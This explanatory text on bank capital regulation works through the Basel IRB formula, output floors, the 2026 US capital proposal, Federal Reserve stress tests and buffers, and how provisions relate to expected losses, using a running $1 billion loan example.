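The last step is the maturity adjustment. A loan with five years to run can lose value without defaulting, because the borrower's credit quality may decline and the loan would then sell for less. To estimate this effect, the Committee used a model that values loans at market prices, similar to a commercial product called KMV Portfolio Manager. It calculated the 99.9 percent loss for a grid of PDs and maturities, compared each with the loss on a loan of two and a half years, and fitted a smooth curve to the ratios. With M as the maturity in years, the result is

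maturity adjustment = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

At a PD of 1 percent, b is 0.137, and the maturity adjustment multiplies capital by 1 for one-year loans, 1.26 for loans of two and a half years and 1.69 for five-year loans. The adjustment is larger for safe borrowers because their credit quality has more room to worsen. At two and a half years, it adds 59 percent to the capital for a borrower with a PD of 0.1 percent, but only 10 percent for one with a PD of 10 percent.

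If the example loans have two and a half years to run, the bank needs capital of

1.26 × $58.6 million = $73.9 million

Multiplying by 12.5 gives risk-weighted assets of $923 million. The loans therefore have a risk weight of about 92 percent, so each $1 of lending counts as 92 cents of risk-weighted assets.

If the bank had instead lent the same $1 billion to ten companies, $100 million each, its requirement would still be $73.9 million. But two defaults would cost it $90 million, which is more than the capital and the expected loss combined. Even if the companies failed independently, two or more would default in over four years out of a thousand, and their dependence on the same economy would make this more frequent. A bank that exactly meets the formula's requirement may therefore be less safe than the stated level. The Committee set the formula for well-diversified banks and left concentrated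 ones to their supervisors, who can act in a separate review.

### The same average with a different tail

In the table below, PD is 1 percent, LGD is 45 percent and the expected loss is $4.5 million. Only the asset correlation changes, and the amounts do not include the maturity adjustment.

| Asset correlation | Where the Basel rules use this value | Default rate in the 1-in-1,000 year | Loss in that year | Unexpected loss |
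|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere | 1.0% | $4.5m | $0 |
| 0.04 | Credit cards and similar revolving credit | 4.1% | $18.3m | $13.8m |
| 0.15 | Home mortgages | 11.0% | $49.6m | $45.1m |
| 0.193 | Large companies with a PD of 1% | 14.0% | $63.1m | $58.6m |
| 0.24 | Upper limit for large companies | 17.6% | $79.1m | $74.6m |

Knowing that the bank loses $4.5 million in an average year is not enough to tell whether it would lose $18 million or $79 million in the bad year. A more precise estimate of the average would not help. To estimate the correlation, an analyst needs to see how much default rates vary from year to year, which takes many years of data, preferably including some bad years.

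The zero in the first row is a little artificial, because the formula treats the portfolio as infinitely many tiny loans. In a real portfolio of 1,000 independent loans, bad luck alone puts the cut-off at about $9.5 million.

If the PD in the example doubled from 1 to 2 percent, the expected loss would also double, but the capital requirement would rise by only about a quarter, from $73.9 million to $91.9 million. One reason is that the Basel rules assign a lower correlation to riskier companies.

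### Where the correlations came from

Banks don't estimate asset correlations for the formula. The Committee set them for companies after studying default records from supervisors in the G10, a group of large economies. It found that riskier companies had lower correlations, which makes sense if a shaky company is more likely to fail because of its own problems than because of a recession. It also found that larger companies had higher correlations, although it described the evidence on size as not completely conclusive. For large companies it settled on a curve that falls from 0.24 at a PD near zero towards 0.12 at a very high PD:

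R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

(This leaves out a term too small to matter.) A PD of 1 percent gives 0.193.

The rules reduce R by up to 0.04 for companies with annual sales below €50 million. If every borrower in the example had sales of €5 million or less, the capital requirement would fall from $73.9 million to $57.9 million. The Basel Committee's current rules multiply R by 1.25 for large or unregulated financial firms. The same loans to such firms would require $94.4 million in capital.

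The Committee derived the correlations for household loans less directly. It took the capital amounts that large international banks had calculated with their own models and worked out which correlations would make the Basel formula produce roughly the same amounts. It did a similar exercise with supervisors' records of how much losses had varied. The correlations derived from the banks' figures can be no better than the banks' models. The household correlations also absorb other effects. For example, the mortgage correlation of 0.15 is high partly because mortgages last so long and the formula has no separate maturity adjustment for household loans.

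### Why LGD has to come from a downturn

The formula converts a normal PD into a bad-year PD but has no equivalent step for LGD, so the bank has to supply an LGD that already reflects bad conditions. If the example bank used its average LGD of 35 percent instead, its capital requirement would fall from $73.9 million to $57.4 million, because the formula would combine bad-year defaults with normal recoveries.

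The Committee considered writing a function to convert average LGDs into downturn LGDs, as it had for PDs. It decided against it because banks' methods for estimating LGD were still changing, and the right conversion might depend on the type of loan and collateral. This leaves a slight mismatch, because a bank can estimate a downturn LGD from the recessions in its records, but those are unlikely to include a one-in-a-thousand-year recession, when collateral might sell for even less.

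Loans already in default need a separate rule. Their PD is 100 percent in any year, good or bad, so subtracting the expected loss would leave a capital requirement of zero, even though nobody knows yet how much the bank will recover. The rules therefore set K for these loans at the downturn LGD minus the bank's best estimate of the loss, or at zero if the difference is negative. If the bank's best estimate is 38 percent and its downturn LGD is 45 percent, it needs 7 cents of capital per dollar of the loan.

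### What 99.9 percent buys

Raising the confidence level from 99 to 99.9 percent nearly doubles the example loss, from $32.9 million to $63.1 million. A supervisor could not use any historical record to justify choosing 99.9 percent over, say, 99.8 percent. Whether anyone can test the level at all is a separate problem.

The high confidence level leaves a margin for errors in the inputs, but modest errors use up much of it. Suppose the bank estimates a PD of 1 percent but the true long-run rate is 1.5 percent. In the model, losses would then pass $63.1 million about once in 430 years instead of once in 1,000. If the PD were right but the true correlation were 0.24, the frequency would rise by about as much. A bank could easily make both errors.

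The margin also has to make up for weaker forms of capital. Only $41.5 million of the $73.9 million has to be common equity. Together with provisions of $4.5 million, that equity would cover default losses in all but about one year in 290. The weaker instruments are supposed to absorb any losses beyond that, but they may do so only once the bank is failing.

All these frequencies also depend on the Committee's assumption that the economy and each company's luck are normally distributed. If very bad years are more common than this assumption implies, the true frequencies are higher.

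### Beyond the cut-off

The cut-off is a quantile, so it does not measure how much a bank loses in the years when losses exceed it. Two banks could each lose more than $63 million in one year out of a thousand, with one losing $65 million in that year and the other $650 million. They would have the same value-at-risk and, if their expected losses also matched, the same unexpected loss.

Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond the cut-off, so it would differ between the two banks. In the running example it is about $79 million, compared with a value-at-risk of $63.1 million. The gap is modest because the probability of larger losses falls steadily in the model's tail. It could be much larger for a bank with a few huge loans, or with insurance-like contracts that pay out only in a catastrophe.

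Expected shortfall has its own weakness, because it depends on the part of the curve with the least data. In the example, about $15 million of the $79 million comes from an assumption about the shape of the curve beyond a point that no bank has observed. A supervisor still needs a model or a scenario to learn about losses past the cut-off.

In 2026, US regulators proposed switching from value-at-risk to expected shortfall for market risk, the risk of trading losses when prices move. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) cites better coverage of the tail as the reason. The Basel formula for loans still uses the quantile.

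### Two banks, one portfolio

Supervisors fix the correlation and the confidence level. Banks on the foundation version of the IRB approach estimate only PDs and use LGDs and EADs that the rules prescribe, while banks on the advanced version may estimate these too. For specialised lending, such as a loan to be repaid from a single power plant's revenue, a bank that can't estimate PD to the required standard has to sort these loans into categories with fixed risk weights.

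A bank with lower PD and LGD estimates needs less capital. Suppose a second bank owns the same $1 billion of loans but estimates a PD of 0.7 percent and an LGD of 35 percent. Neither figure would look absurd to an outsider.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| LGD | 45% | 35% |
| Capital requirement | $73.9m | $50.1m |
| Risk-weighted assets | $923m | $626m |

With $80 million of capital, the first bank would report a capital ratio of 8.7 percent and the second 12.8 percent. An investor would naturally conclude that the second bank was safer.

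A 2013 Basel Committee comparison of how large banks rated the same borrowers found that the banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but gave them different PDs and LGDs, and therefore different risk weights. Some of this is honest disagreement, because companies with good ratings rarely default and two careful banks with different histories can arrive at different PDs for them. But a bank also saves money when its estimates are low, and weakly capitalized banks in the euro area have set smaller provisions than stronger banks for the same borrowers. A supervisor can't easily tell whether a bank's estimate is low because the bank was optimistic or because it happened to see few defaults.

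### The output floor

The Committee's main answer to this problem is the output floor. A bank that uses its own models must also calculate its RWA with standard risk weights, which supervisors set for all banks. The RWA it uses for its capital requirement can't be lower than 72.5 percent of the standard total.

Suppose the two banks have no other assets and the standard weight for these loans is 100 percent. The standard total is then $1 billion and the floor is $725 million. The second bank has to use $725 million as its RWA instead of $626 million, which raises its capital requirement from $50.1 million to $58 million. The first bank is already above the floor, so its requirement stays the same.

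The floor limits how much a bank can gain from low estimates, but the two banks still report different numbers for the same loans. The floor also has no effect on a bank that underestimates risk if its calculated requirement stays above the floor. If the true PD of the first bank's loans were 1.5 percent, it should have $84.5 million of capital instead of $73.9 million, and the floor would not reveal the shortfall. Because standard weights are crude, the floor can also raise the requirement for a bank whose borrowers are unusually safe.

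### The US proposal to drop the models

US regulators have proposed going much further. Today the largest US banks calculate their capital ratios twice, once with their own models and once with standard weights, and the lower ratio counts. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) traces this requirement to the 2011 implementation of the Collins Amendment, a law that makes the generally applicable capital rules a minimum for every bank. The requirement is in effect an output floor of 100 percent. The standard US weight for corporate loans is 100 percent, so the first bank in the example would have RWA of $1 billion under standard weights and $923 million under its own model. The higher RWA gives the lower capital ratio, so the bank's model would make no difference for these loans.

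On March 19, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed to abolish the models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. The change would apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026), and to other banks that opt in. These banks would calculate one set of ratios, using a new, more detailed table of standard weights.

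A loan to an investment-grade company would have a weight of 65 percent, down from 100. According to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*, the agencies estimate that about 53 percent of the corporate loans on the balance sheets of the very largest banks would qualify. The weight on a home loan would depend on the loan's size relative to the house's value. The operational risk requirement would depend mainly on a bank's volume of business over three years. An abandoned 2023 version of the proposal would have multiplied this requirement by a factor reflecting the bank's own past losses, but the new version would not.

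A bank whose rating system met certain standards would still use its own internal ratings to decide which companies count as investment grade, so an optimistic bank could move a borrower to a lower weight. But it would gain nothing by estimating a PD of 0.1 percent instead of 0.2 percent for a company that already qualified.

Banks could also keep using their own models for market risk, where the proposal departs from the Basel rules in the other direction. Michael Barr, the one Federal Reserve governor to vote against it, objected that the proposal discards the output floor for market risk, which limits how far a bank's model can reduce its requirement below the standard result. He also objected that it treats the standard calculation as a cap, so a bank whose model shows more risk would need no more capital than that calculation requires. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals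 by Governor Michael S. Barr*, warned that the proposal would encourage other countries to abandon the floor too.

The proposal was close to adoption in early December 2026 but not yet final. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress to expect a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The Board then scheduled the vote for December 10 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). The March text gave banks no compliance date, and without one, risk teams would struggle to get resources for the work, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*.

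### Should banks use their own models?

A good model can distinguish between borrowers that a table of weights treats the same. For a loan with an LGD of 45 percent and two and a half years to run, the Basel formula gives a weight of about 30 percent to a company with a PD of 0.1 percent and 49 percent to one with a PD of 0.25 percent. The US proposal would give both companies a weight of 65 percent if they were investment grade. Banks would then have a reason to prefer the weaker company, much as they preferred higher-paying mortgage securities before 2008. The new table has more categories than the old one, but Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long awaited Basel III endgame reproposal* describes it as less tailored than internal models.

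A bank can also learn about its borrowers by building models. This has become a weaker reason to let banks use their own models to set their minimum capital, because they now have to forecast defaults for their provisions anyway, and a bank that wants good models for pricing loans can keep them either way.

FedFin's *The Value Add of Advanced Approach U.S. Capital Requirements* (2018), a consultancy's analysis, concluded that internal models added nothing to safety at large but relatively simple US banks, because the standard calculation or the stress test usually required more capital already. It also argued that the models distracted managers and supervisors who might otherwise have noticed new risks. The conclusion is specific to the US system. In a country where the floor is 72.5 percent, a model can reduce a bank's requirement considerably, so the model's accuracy matters much more.

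The other objection is that nobody can compare the results. Forvis Mazars' *U.S. Reg Capital Framework* lists reducing "unwarranted divergence in risk measurement" among the US agencies' aims. Some divergence is warranted, because banks with different borrowers ought to have different risk weights. Standard weights remove the differences that come from optimism, along with some that come from real knowledge.

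US regulators largely agree on this. The 2023 proposal, which Barr supported, would also have replaced internal models for credit and operational risk (OCC 2023). Barr objected to the 2026 package mostly over the amount of capital it would require. Together with planned changes to the stress tests, the package would reduce the CET1 requirements of the largest banks by about 4.8 percent. A regulator could adopt standard weights but set them high enough to leave total requirements unchanged.

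Barr also wanted the largest banks to keep calculating their ratios in two ways, because different methods pick up different risks and the simpler calculation costs a large bank very little. This seems right, although comparing the results won't reveal a risk that both methods miss. When the results differ, a supervisor at least knows where to look. The banks' trade groups take nearly the opposite view. In the Financial Services Forum's *Joint trades comment on regulatory capital and standardized approach* (2026), they support more risk-sensitive weights but argue that the minimum requirements and the stress test still make banks hold capital twice for some of the same trading and operational risks.

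## Projecting a stress loss and turning it into a buffer

The Basel formula reduces the whole economy to a single random number. To set the buffer that banks hold on top of the minimum requirement, the Federal Reserve instead writes out a hypothetical recession quarter by quarter and estimates what each large bank would earn and lose in it. The further a bank's CET1 ratio falls from its starting level to its lowest quarter, the larger its buffer.

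### Writing the recession

A stress scenario is a table of numbers. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve set values for 28 economic variables in every quarter from early 2026 to early 2029. Sixteen describe the United States, and the other twelve cover output, inflation and exchange rates in four foreign regions.

The Federal Reserve sets the path of unemployment first. Under its current guide, unemployment rises to at least 10 percent and peaks six to eight quarters into the scenario. The staff feed this path into a small model of the US economy, which calculates how far output and then inflation would fall. The model uses these results to derive the short-term interest rate that a central bank would probably set. In the 2026 scenario, inflation drops from 2.8 to 1 percent by the end of the first year, and the short-term rate drops from 3.7 to 0.1 percent. Choosing each number separately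 could easily produce a combination that makes no economic sense.

Most other variables have their own guides, which often give a range. The guide for commercial property prices, for example, gives a fall of 30 to 45 percent, and the Federal Reserve's Board chose 39 percent. For most variables, the Board picked values near the top third of the range. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden shock to market prices, and banks with large trading or custody businesses face the default of their biggest trading partner.

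The Federal Reserve compares the main US variables with those of the year before:

| Variable | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
| Extra yield on medium-grade corporate bonds | up 3.9 points to 5.0 | up 4.7 points to 5.7 |
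| 3-month Treasury rate | down 4.3 points to 0.1% | down 3.6 points to 0.1% |
| 10-year Treasury yield | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |

### Leaning against the cycle

The hypothetical recession is deeper when the actual economy is doing well, because unemployment has to reach 10 percent wherever it starts. In the 2025 test, unemployment started at 4.1 percent and had to rise by 5.9 points. If it had started at 7 percent, a rise of 3 points would have been enough.

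The guides for share and house prices work in a similar way. Share prices rose 16 percent during 2025, so the guide called for a larger fall in the 2026 scenario. House prices had been roughly flat for two years and had fallen relative to incomes, so the guide called for a smaller fall.

The Federal Reserve does this to keep the test from amplifying booms and slumps. If the scenario always raised unemployment 5 points above its current level, the peak in a boom would be perhaps 9 percent, and banks would need little extra capital. In a slump the peak would be 14 or 15 percent, and banks would have to raise more capital just when their losses were mounting and investors were least willing to provide it.

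The scenario has no stated probability, but a recession of roughly this depth is plausible. The Federal Reserve describes the 2007–09 recession as comparable in size and length, and US unemployment has reached 10 percent in three recessions since the Second World War (in 1982, 2009 and 2020). The exact combination of a 58 percent fall in share prices, a 39 percent fall in commercial property prices and the other values in the table is much rarer, but there is too little history to estimate how much rarer.

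A supervisor who makes scenarios harsher during booms would also find it hard to keep their probability fixed. Unemployment is far less likely to reach 10 percent within two years if it starts at 4 percent than if it starts at 8. To make every year's scenario a one-in-fifty event, the supervisor would probably have to write a milder recession during a boom, which the Federal Reserve is trying to avoid.

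### From a recession to a capital ratio

The Federal Reserve uses models to project nine quarters of losses for each type of loan. In its *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, the banks lose 1.5 percent of their ordinary home mortgages but 17.1 percent of their credit card balances. The loss rate across all loans is 6.9 percent. By bank, it ranges from 0.7 percent at Charles Schwab, a broker that lends little to risky borrowers, to 20.7 percent at Synchrony, which mostly issues credit cards.

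For commercial and industrial loans, the loss rate is 9.0 percent. Applied to the $1 billion of corporate loans in the running example, it gives a loss of $90 million, well above the $63.1 million that the Basel formula gives for a one-in-a-thousand year. But the $90 million builds up over nine quarters rather than four, and the Federal Reserve's category includes small-business loans and corporate credit cards, which may well be riskier than the loans in the example. The higher figure therefore does not show that the Basel formula is too lenient.

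The models also project revenue. For all 32 banks together, the nine quarters look like this:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue after operating expenses | 719.0 |
| Provisions for loan losses | −634.7 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37.1 |
| Credit losses on securities | −6.5 |
| Other losses | −39.5 |
| Profit before tax | 1.2 |

The operating expenses include $211 billion for events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The headline loss of nearly $708 billion excludes that $211 billion, and it includes $625 billion of loan losses rather than the $635 billion of provisions. The provisions are larger because they must cover the loan losses and also leave the bank with enough set aside at the end of each quarter for the losses still to come.

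Over the full nine quarters of the severe recession, the banks roughly break even, and their combined CET1 ratio slips only from 12.8 to 12.7 percent. But losses run ahead of revenue at first, and the ratio reaches its low of 11.2 percent in the fourth quarter. With about $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that fall of 1.6 points amounts to roughly $200 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve uses the lowest point because a bank that failed in the fourth quarter would not earn the revenue projected for later quarters.

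The models generally assume that a bank's assets stay the same size throughout, so a bank can't improve its result by planning to stop lending when the recession arrives. Allowing this would defeat one purpose of the test, which is to ensure that banks can keep lending.

The buffer depends on how far a bank's capital ratio falls, and ranking banks by that fall can give a very different order from ranking them by their level of capital. DB USA, part of Deutsche Bank, falls from 22.6 percent to 14.4, while Wells Fargo falls from 10.6 percent to 9.2. DB USA's lowest ratio is higher than Wells Fargo's starting ratio, but DB USA loses almost six times as many percentage points, so it needs a much larger buffer. Charles Schwab's ratio never drops below its starting point, because the bank earns far more than it loses in this recession.

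### The formula for the buffer

*Smoothing the Stress Test*, a policy note from the Levy Economics Institute (2026), gives the formula for the stress capital buffer. In words, it is

SCB = the larger of 2.5 percent and (projected fall in CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends)

with the dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The projection itself leaves out dividends on common shares, so adding them here doesn't count them twice.

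The formula does not include share buybacks, but they used to affect how much capital a bank needed. Before the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) introduced the SCB, large banks had a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent and had to show, in a separate exercise, that they would stay above their minimum ratios in the stress scenario. That exercise assumed that a bank would make all its planned dividend payments and buybacks for nine quarters. If a bank planned to pay dividends worth 0.6 percent of its risk-weighted assets each year and to buy back shares worth another 1 percent, it needed 3.6 percentage points of capital for these payouts under the old rules. Under the SCB it needs only 0.6. The old assumption was rather unrealistic, because a bank can stop buying back its shares at any time.

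Now take a bank whose CET1 ratio falls by 2.8 points in the test, with planned dividends of 0.6:

SCB = 2.8 + 0.6 = 3.4 percent

The bank is also large enough to pay a surcharge of 1 percent, the lowest rate for banks whose failure could damage the world financial system. Its full CET1 requirement is

4.5 + 3.4 + 1.0 = 8.9 percent

If the projected fall were 1.6 points, the sum would be 2.2 percent, so the floor of 2.5 percent would apply and the requirement would be 8.0 percent. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the difference between the two requirements is $4.5 billion of capital. The two falls are the actual combined results of the 2024 and 2026 tests.

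With dividends of 0.6 points, any fall of less than 1.9 points leads to the same 2.5 percent buffer, so the floor hides differences among the safer banks. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists 33 banks, 14 of which have a buffer of exactly 2.5 percent. The largest buffer is DB USA's, at 11.5 percent.

Two of those 14 banks, First Citizens and Synchrony, are at 2.5 percent only because no stress test has set their buffers yet. This makes little difference for Synchrony, whose ratio falls by just 0.1 points in the 2026 test. First Citizens' ratio falls from 11.2 to 6.7 percent. Under the formula, that result would have given it a buffer of at least 4.5 percent and a requirement of at least 9.0 percent, but the freeze on buffers kept its buffer at the 2.5 percent floor and its requirement at 7.0 percent. The two-year averaging that Campbell reported begins with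 the 2028 cycle.

### What happens below the requirement

Below 8.9 percent in the example, the limit on dividends, buybacks and discretionary bonuses tightens as the buffer shrinks, in steps that the Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge* lays down. The example bank has 4.4 points of buffer on top of the 4.5 percent minimum, so each step is 1.1 points wide:

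| CET1 ratio | Most the bank may pay out, as a share of eligible income |
|---|---|
| Above 8.9% | No limit |
| Above 7.8%, up to 8.9% | 60% |
| Above 6.7%, up to 7.8% | 40% |
| Above 5.6%, up to 6.7% | 20% |
| 5.6% or less | Nothing |

(This assumes that the bank has no shortage of the weaker kinds of capital, which have requirements of their own.)

Eligible income is either the bank's profit over the past four quarters minus what it has already paid out, or its average quarterly profit over the same period, whichever is larger. If the bank earned $1 billion in each of the four quarters and paid out $3.2 billion in total, it has $0.8 billion left over, so its eligible income is the $1 billion average. At a CET1 ratio of 8 percent, it could pay out up to $600 million this quarter. Without the second measure, a bank that had paid out everything it earned would have to cancel its dividend as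 soon as it fell below the requirement.

If eligible income is negative and the remaining buffer is smaller than the SCB, the bank may not pay out anything unless the Federal Reserve grants an exception.

### A smaller fall from larger losses

In 2025, American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reported a projected fall of 1.8 points, down from 2.8 the year before. The projected fall in 2026 was 1.6 points. Projected loan losses rose between 2025 and 2026, so the smaller fall doesn't mean that the banks' loans were getting safer. Banks had about 10 percent more loans, with much of the growth in credit cards and business lending, and the scenario was harsher on corporate bonds and commercial property.

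The main reason is higher projected revenue. Banks had earned more from interest during 2025, and the Federal Reserve's models project higher interest income under stress for a bank that has recently earned more. Interest rates also stayed higher in the 2026 scenario, which raised projected income further. Bonds gain value when rates fall, and rates fell less than in the previous scenario, so banks made smaller gains on their bonds. The extra interest income outweighed both the smaller bond gains and the additional loan losses.

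The 2025 test also covered only 22 banks, while the 2026 test covered 32, because many of the smaller ones take part only every other year. The Federal Reserve (2026) therefore warns that the totals are not fully comparable. The banks also began the 2026 test with less capital, because their combined capital ratio had fallen from 13.2 to 12.8 percent during 2025. As a result, the ratio reached a lower minimum in the 2026 test (11.2 percent) than in the 2025 test (11.5 percent), even though it fell by less.

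The Levy Economics Institute sees a flaw in how the test treats high interest rates. The test counts all the extra income that banks earn from high rates. But high rates also reduce the value of bonds and fixed-rate loans that banks already own, and regulatory capital reflects only part of those losses until the bank sells the assets. The problem doesn't show up in the test's scenario, because inflation and interest rates always fall during a recession in the Federal Reserve's model. A recession caused by something like an energy shock could raise unemployment and inflation together, and the central bank might keep rates high. Borrowers would then default while bond values stayed low and depositors moved their money elsewhere for better returns.

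This criticism seems right about the scenario. The 2026 results include $43 billion of gains on securities and related items at the banks that have to count them, and a recession with high rates could turn those gains into losses. Whether the buffers are too small, and by how much, depends on how many long-dated bonds each bank holds and how quickly its depositors would leave. Someone would have to run the second scenario to find out.

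### Searching for a worse scenario

No single recession is the worst case for every bank. The Federal Reserve notes that a fall in long-term rates can help one bank and hurt another, depending on what they own. It still uses the same main scenario for every bank so that the results are comparable. Because that scenario can miss a bank's particular weaknesses, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires each large bank to design at least one scenario of its own that targets them. But a bank's managers may not know what those weaknesses are, or may prefer not to look for them.

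In 2009 the mathematician Thomas Breuer and three co-authors proposed searching for scenarios systematically. The tester first needs a measure of how plausible a scenario is. They used the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of values in the scenario and μ is the list of values that forecasters expect. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable usually changes and which ones tend to move together. With a single variable, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the forecast. With several, a scenario gets a larger distance if it combines movements that rarely happen together. The tester chooses a maximum distance and uses a computer to find the scenario within it that costs this particular bank the most.

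Suppose a bank loses $10 million for each standard deviation by which unemployment exceeds its forecast, and $30 million for each standard deviation by which house prices fall below theirs. These two deviations tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.6.

| Scenario | Unemployment (standard deviations worse) | House prices (standard deviations worse) | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
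| Unemployment jumps, house prices as forecast | 3.0 | 0 | 3.75 | $30m |
| Unemployment jumps, house prices fall as they usually would | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | $84m |
| Worst scenario within a distance of 3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | $111m |

The first scenario is the mildest and also the least plausible, because house prices seldom hold steady while unemployment soars. A tester who changes only one variable can easily produce a scenario like it. The second is what a sensible economist would write. The third is exactly as plausible as the second by this measure, but the bank loses about a third more in it because the search that produced it factored in the bank's heavy exposure to housing.

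The search can also supply the missing probability, if we trust the model. If both variables follow a normal distribution, this bank has about a 0.13 percent chance of losing more than $111 million. But the correlation of 0.6 comes from past data, and it could be much higher in a crisis. A tester could repeat the search with higher correlations to see how much the result changes. The search also covers only the variables on the tester's list, so a search without interest rates can't find the recession that worries the Levy Economics Institute.

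In a reverse stress test, a bank supposes that it has failed and asks what could have caused the failure. British regulators began to require these tests after the financial crisis, partly because managers who choose their own scenarios tend to choose ones that their bank survives.

In the small example, suppose a loss of $150 million would reduce the bank's capital to its minimum. The most plausible scenario in which the bank loses this much has unemployment 3.1 standard deviations worse than the forecast and house prices 4.0 worse, at a distance of about 4.1. This calculation reverses Breuer's method, which finds the largest loss for a fixed level of plausibility.

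Real reverse stress tests usually involve less calculation and more argument, since many of the things that can destroy a bank are not economic variables. A trader could hide enormous losses, or a rumor could lead depositors to withdraw their money while the CET1 ratio was still well above the minimum. Managers have to decide what counts as failure before they start, because if they look only for ways the bank could run out of capital, they will miss ways it could run out of cash.

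## Combining the three without counting a loss twice

When a company defaults in a recession and costs its bank $450,000, that loss counts toward all three measures: the long-run average, the loss in a very bad year and the stress loss. A bank that covered each measure separately would set aside money for the same default three times. Regulators avoid most of this by taking expected losses out of the capital requirement, and by letting a bank use up its buffer in a recession as long as it still meets the minimum requirement. Banks argue that some double counting remains.

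### Taking expected losses out of capital

Early drafts of Basel II, the version of the international rules that introduced the IRB approach, required capital for both expected and unexpected losses. The bank in the running example would have needed $78.4 million, which is the $73.9 million from the final formula plus $4.5 million for expected losses. It could have counted its provisions towards the $4.5 million.

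The Basel Committee's press release *Basel II* (2003) describes this as a compromise between countries with different accounting rules and different powers over provisions. A supervisor who couldn't order a bank to increase its provisions could at least make it hold capital instead. *Caruana*, a Risk.net article about the Committee's chairman at the time, reports US banks' objection that they traditionally covered expected losses with provisions. Credit card lenders also expect to pay for ordinary defaults out of the interest they charge, and the drafts already left out three-quarters of the expected loss on cards.

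In October 2003 the Basel Committee met in Madrid, and members from 13 countries agreed to require capital only for unexpected losses, "some grudgingly" according to American Banker's *D.C. Speaks*. The rules set risk weights directly for some specialised loans, so the Committee had to split each of those weights in two. Its *Modifications to the capital treatment for expected and unexpected credit losses* (2004) divides the 75 percent weight on a "strong" loan into 70 percent for unexpected losses and 5 percent for expected ones, and the 350 percent weight on a "weak" loan into 250 and 100 percent.

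A bank whose provisions equaled its expected losses needed the same total as before. In the example, that total is $73.9 million of capital and $4.5 million of provisions under either version. The change mattered for banks whose provisions were above or below their expected losses.

### When provisions don't match

Under the current rules, an IRB bank whose provisions fall below its regulatory EL must deduct the whole shortfall from CET1. The Basel Committee originally split the deduction equally between Tier 1 capital, which is mostly common equity, and Tier 2, the weaker category that includes long-term debt. If provisions exceed EL, the Committee lets the bank count the excess as Tier 2 capital, up to 0.6 percent of its IRB credit RWA. The supervisor must first consider whether the bank's EL fully reflects market conditions, because underestimating EL would also produce an excess.

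The Committee's first proposal capped the excess at 20 percent of a bank's Tier 2 capital. Commenters warned of a perverse incentive. A bank could, for example, have raised its limit by issuing more debt.

With $923 million of credit RWA, the limit for the example bank is $5.5 million:

| Millions of dollars | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Regulatory EL | 4.5 | 4.5 |
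| Excess | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Amount that counts as Tier 2 capital | 0.8 | 5.5 |

Before tax, the larger CECL provisions leave the bank with $5.0 million less CET1 than under IFRS 9, or about 0.55 percent of RWA, but $4.7 million of this counts as Tier 2 capital. Using CECL instead of IFRS 9 therefore noticeably lowers the bank's CET1 ratio but hardly affects its total capital ratio. Docherty, in *Integration into Regulatory Capital Frameworks*, describes regulatory capital as the place where provisions "become real", because a bank that falls short has to retain earnings or raise money.

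A shortfall can arise even at a bank that follows its accounting standard correctly. Suppose the economy is strong and none of the example loans have deteriorated. With a 12-month PD of 0.8 percent and an LGD of 35 percent, the IFRS 9 provision is $2.8 million. If regulatory EL is still $4.5 million, the bank deducts the $1.7 million difference from CET1. When the economy weakens and provisions rise to $4.5 million, the extra provisions reduce profit by $1.7 million, but the deduction disappears, so CET1 stays the same, ignoring tax. An increase in provisions therefore reduces CET1 only once provisions exceed regulatory EL.

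The standardized approach has no such floor. Banks using it don't estimate PD or LGD for their capital requirement, so they have no regulatory EL to compare with their provisions. Instead, they may count general provisions, which cover losses they can't yet identify, as Tier 2 capital up to 1.25 percent of credit RWA. The example loans have $1 billion of standardized RWA, so the limit is $12.5 million. The $7.6 million of CECL provisions on healthy loans would fit within that limit. The other $2.8 million might not qualify, because the rules exclude provisions for identified deterioration, even when it is identified in a group of loans rather than a single loan.

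The Committee never took expected losses out of the standard risk weights, so even the first dollar of general provisions can count as capital. If US regulators abolish internal credit models as proposed, the largest US banks will no longer need to calculate expected losses for regulatory purposes. Detecting inadequate provisions would then depend on auditors and supervisors, because shortfalls would no longer be automatically deducted from capital.

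### Why the two expected losses differ

The IFRS 9 bank's $0.8 million excess might look like a sign of caution. It is actually the net result of several differences between the accounting and regulatory definitions. The table below changes one at a time, assuming that the deteriorated loans have a 12-month PD of 3 percent:

| Change in definition | Effect | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory EL | | $4.50m |
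| Use the average LGD of 35% instead of the downturn LGD of 45% | −$1.00m | $3.50m |
| Use current 12-month PDs instead of the long-run PD of 1% | +$0.07m | $3.57m |
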